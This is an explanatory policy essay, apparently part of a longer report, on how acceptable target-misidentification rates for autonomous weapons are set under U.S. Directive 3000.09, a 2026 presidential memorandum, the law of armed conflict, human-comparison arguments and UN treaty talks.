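Someone has to decide whether a weapon's measured error rate is low enough for troops to use the weapon. Neither American policy on autonomous weapons nor the law of armed conflict sets a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target. Both leave the limit to officials, lawyers and commanders, who disagree about what to compare the weapon with. Some governments and campaigners think no error rate is low enough if the targets are people.

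### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests realistic enough to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stop or ask the operator for instructions if it cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended.

The directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, which include unacceptable harm to bystanders as well as attacks on the wrong target. The closest it comes to an error rate is the glossary's definition of minimising failure as "reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible, because a weapon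 that never fires would have no unintended engagements. But the directive does not define an acceptable level. It gives an under secretary oversight of research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself.

It makes sense to avoid a single figure, because a wrong-target rate of 1 per cent might be tolerable in a closed stretch of sea but not in a city. The directive accordingly ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But each group of reviewers can then choose its own figure, and outsiders may never learn what it was. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

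Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review because of an urgent military need. Before fielding, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the input data and the weapon's use, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The second check is useful for a recogniser because a weapon with a slightly higher error rate that engineers can correct in two days may be safer over a long war than one that takes six months to correct.

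Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The exemption would probably cover some weapons with a record of fatal misidentifications, such as the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

A weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different. This list is a good one because much the same changes can alter a recogniser's error rates. But it can be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. In the earlier example of a software update, overall accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent while the share of buses reported as targets rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A programme manager who looked only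 at overall accuracy might see a routine improvement rather than a substantial change.

The rules on re-testing have a similar gap. The test office can order extra tests for each new or revised "operating state" of the weapon, such as a new search mode. Retraining a recogniser may add no states, because the weapon still searches, tracks and attacks, but it changes which tracked objects the weapon attacks. The more general requirement that critical safety features must not have degraded covers this case if the programme treats the recogniser's false report rate as a safety feature.

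### Revision and faster approval in 2026

These rules may already be out of date. In June, the president ordered an update by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive.

The memorandum distinguishes reliability, the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", from robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Accuracy figures often don't separate the two. A figure from a test range is evidence of reliability. An error rate of 18 per cent in the open and 50 per cent in snow would show poor robustness, however precisely testers had measured the first number. The memorandum sets no minimum for either property, but it ordered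 standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, and these could include a minimum.

Other changes point towards faster fielding. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text predicts that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

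In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. It applies to any such weapon that has a recogniser, though it is not specifically about autonomy. The department's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must use test results from other services that face the same threat, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

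Delay is a risk because a base without a working defence can lose people to a drone while the paperwork is under way. It is reasonable for bases to share results for the parts of a weapon that behave the same everywhere, but a recogniser's results transfer less well. Suppose one base tests a weapon in a desert with few birds, and another base on a coast full of gulls borrows the results. A reviewer might find no material change because the system, configuration and use are the same, even though the gulls could multiply the false reports.

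There is also some evidence that practice falls short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Their answers suggest that a reviewer should ask to see the monitoring plan itself. They do not prove that any weapon project broke the rules, because the ten included surveillance and decision tools as well as target recognition, and some were at an early stage.

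### Doubt, precautions and legal review

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States has not joined it but accepts that the rules of distinction and proportionality bind all states. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains how they bear on weapons that can misidentify targets:

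| Rule | What it demands | Accuracy evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | The confusion matrix for the objects in the area |
| Doubt | Do not attack if there is doubt about the legal status of a person or object | The share of target reports that are correct there |
| Feasible precautions | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are not civilian | Results with and without each extra check |
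| Proportionality | Do not attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | The chance of a wrong-target attack, and who would be nearby |

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and Trumbull stresses that the law does not demand certainty. Commanders must make reasonable, good-faith judgements from the information they have or should have. A commander could therefore have serious doubt about a recogniser's reports in one place and little doubt about the same recogniser's reports in another. In an earlier example, the share of target reports that were correct fell from 98 to 49 per cent where targets were rarer, and a commander who knew the lower figure could hardly claim to have no doubt.

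Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The article doesn't specify an error rate or a test method, or require the state to publish the result. The American directive requires similar legal reviews as a matter of policy, and extends them to modifications. A review of a recogniser has to consider the scenes where it is expected to be used, because a lawyer who knows only that a weapon "attacks armoured vehicles" can't tell whether it will do so lawfully in a suburb.

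The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical drone that loiters over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it. In tests, the drone identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull thinks this looks legally problematic at first, but that a commander could make the drone's use lawful. The commander could launch it only at night, when buses are empty, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where most buses park, and fit a smaller warhead.

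The earlier formula for a single search shows how much limits on where and when the drone searches could reduce the risk. Suppose the area contains one armoured vehicle, and the drone mistakes only school buses for it. If the drone would pass 20 buses on average in a full daytime search, it has a 57 per cent chance of attacking one. If only one bus on average is outside the excluded zones at night, the chance is 5 per cent, and the bus is probably empty. The recogniser's error rates are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who considered only those rates would miss most of the difference.

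The example also has a weakness that Trumbull does not discuss, which is that darkness changes the operating conditions. A parked bus with a cold engine looks different to a heat sensor from a bus in daytime traffic, and the drone may confuse it with an armoured vehicle more or less often than one time in ten. If all the tests took place in daylight, the commander does not know the error rate in the dark. The tests have to cover the restrictions that will apply in use.

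### Fewer errors than people

One way to make up for the missing number is to compare the weapon with people who do the same job. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could in some situations obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, partly because they need not shoot first to protect themselves. On this view, it would be wrong to reject a weapon with a 1 per cent error rate in favour of a human crew with a 3 per cent rate. The presidential memorandum makes the related claim that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it does not propose comparing weapons with people as a test.

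The Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that supplies it, fell out in 2026 partly over AI's current reliability. According to NDTV, the company insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Someone could accept Arkin's standard and still agree with Anthropic that no present system meets it.

A practical objection to the human standard is that people don't have a stable error rate either. Silk (1995) examined U.S. Army tests in which people searched images for military vehicles, in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. In one group of tests, 22 military observers and 17 civilian analysts each looked at 60 pictures of scale models. The pictures resembled infrared images, and most contained three to seven targets. Another test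 used real infrared images, about 85 per cent of which contained exactly one target.

In the test with real images, ten background scenes each appeared in seven versions that differed only in the pixels of the target. In six versions, image processing made the vehicle look less like a vehicle. The 36 observers missed the disguised vehicles more often and also raised more false alarms in those images, although the backgrounds were identical. The treatments that caused the most misses tended to cause the most false alarms. Silk's explanation is that the observers had learned to expect one target in each image, so when they failed to find the real one they were more likely to pick something else.

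In the pictures of scale models, observers raised more false alarms when the background was more cluttered. This did not hold in the other test, where people had learned to expect fewer targets. Silk concluded that the observers' state influenced false alarms much more than clutter did. This was not true of the chance of detecting a real target. He also found that observers differed much more in how readily they reported a target than in how well they could tell targets from background.

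These were laboratory tests with still images, and nobody deliberately varied the observers' expectations within a test. The two groups of images also differed in other ways. Silk advised against using his model to predict false alarms until researchers had run new tests with controlled preparation, and he doubted that observers in combat would habitually expect one target per image. The experiment with altered vehicles is still good evidence that a human false alarm rate from one test may not apply in another. Workload probably matters too, because an analyst who has a minute for each image on a quiet day may have ten seconds during an offensive.

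People's accuracy varies because they get tired, or start to guess when they have found nothing for an hour. These problems don't affect a frozen recogniser, which is an argument for machines. But the variation also lets a developer make a weapon look better than people by choosing when to measure the people.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one analyst searches the same 1,000 objects, 20 of them targets, in two different states of mind. On a quiet front she reports only what she is sure of, and after a warning of an attack she reports anything suspicious. These notional figures assume that her underlying ability to tell targets from other objects is the same in both states:

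| | Targets reported | Other objects reported | Missed targets | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, quiet front | 75% | 1% | 5 | 10 |
| Analyst, after a warning | 91% | 5% | 1.8 | 49 |
| Recogniser | 85% | 3% | 3 | 29 |

A manufacturer could claim that the recogniser makes 40 per cent fewer false reports than the analyst does after a warning. It could also claim that the recogniser finds more targets than she does on the quiet front. Both claims would be true, but the recogniser is slightly worse than the analyst at telling targets from other objects. In the simplest model from signal detection theory, where the scores follow normal curves, she would report about 87 per cent of the targets if she reported 3 per cent of other objects, as the recogniser does.

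The better choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed target and a false report are equally bad, the analyst on the quiet front does best, with 15 errors against the recogniser's 32. If a missed target is 20 times as bad, as it might be for a missile approaching a ship, the analyst's weighted total is 110 on the quiet front and 85 after a warning, against the recogniser's 89. A fair test therefore has to set the weight of each error first and let both the person and the recogniser adjust their thresholds to it.

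The weapon and the people it is compared with should see the same scenes, in the proportions the weapon will encounter in use, and have the same time to decide. Equal time can still be unfair to the people if the real procedure allows them to wait, ask for another view or call a colleague, so testers should then compare the whole human procedure with the whole weapon. The published comparison between Maven and Army analysts gives too little detail to check any of these conditions.

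If people are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the recogniser 1 per cent, a team needs to test each on about 2,300 independent images to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It needs that many again for every condition in which it wants to claim that the recogniser is more accurate. A recogniser that makes half as many mistakes as people would pass a test that only counts mistakes, even if most of its mistakes were on ambulances.

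### Predictable effects in the particular attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, by contrast wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict most others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains the concern that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and so may struggle to apply the rules that protect civilians. A low average error rate over thousands of attacks gives a commander little help in judging the next one.

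The ICRC has also proposed limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. These limits reduce errors even if the recogniser stays the same. In the earlier example of a 50-square-kilometre search with a 30 per cent false report rate, the weapon had a 78 per cent chance of attacking a wrong object when no real target was present. If the search covers 10 square kilometres, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A smaller area and a shorter flight also make it easier to know what is on the ground and to keep the weapon in conditions that testing covered.

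Trumbull replies that uncertainty in war is not new. The situation around a target can also change while a long-range missile is in flight, and nobody considers such missiles unlawful for that reason. But he accepts that long delays and large areas can make it hard to judge civilian harm, and gives the example of a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours.

A stronger reply from supporters of the human standard is that choosing the more predictable weapon can lead to more deaths. Suppose weapon A attacks the wrong object 1 per cent of the time in every scene. Weapon B does so 25 per cent of the time in 2 per cent of scenes and never in the rest, an average of 0.5 per cent. If the commander cannot tell the scenes apart, B is less predictable, but each launch of B is half as likely as a launch of A to attack the wrong object.

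The average error rate is persuasive evidence for one launch against an enemy who does not know in which scenes the weapon often picks the wrong target. It is weaker evidence for a force of 100 weapons, where one such scene would produce about 25 wrong-target attacks at once. It is also weaker if the enemy can recreate such a scene. A fielding decision should therefore also consider how many weapons will be used together and how well the enemy can adapt.

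### Attacks on people

A third group holds that no accuracy figure can justify autonomous attacks on people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC also wants to ban systems that directly target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

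Part of the case against autonomous weapons is the moral claim that a machine should not decide that a person dies, which no test result can confirm or refute. Another part is that a sensor cannot always observe whether a person is a lawful target. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a soldier stops being a lawful target the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Two nearly identical images may therefore need different labels, and more training images will not always make them distinguishable. A further concern, raised by the UN human rights office, is that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. That danger might grow as the weapons became more accurate.

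The strongest argument against banning autonomous weapons that target people is that, if such a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to the deaths of civilians it would have spared. Critics can also argue that people and objects are hard to separate as targets, since attacking an armoured vehicle usually kills its crew. Supporters of a ban can answer that the vehicle is at least a military object for a sensor to recognise. American policy makes a similar distinction for a limited purpose. It exempts supervised autonomous defences from senior approval only if they target objects. Supervised autonomous weapons that target people still need that approval, but the policy does not prohibit them.

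### The UN talks

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, reaffirming the duty to review new weapons and agreeing that risk should be assessed during design, testing and deployment. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Neither text specifies an error rate or a test of predictability.

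A single maximum error rate would be difficult to negotiate in a treaty, since the same rate can mean very different risks in a desert and a suburb. A treaty could instead require each state to set its own upper limit on the chance of a wrong-target attack before each mission, support that limit with evidence from similar conditions, and stop the mission if conditions change. Compliance would be hard to verify, though, because states keep most of their test data secret.

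By late 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

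The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block the result in 2028.
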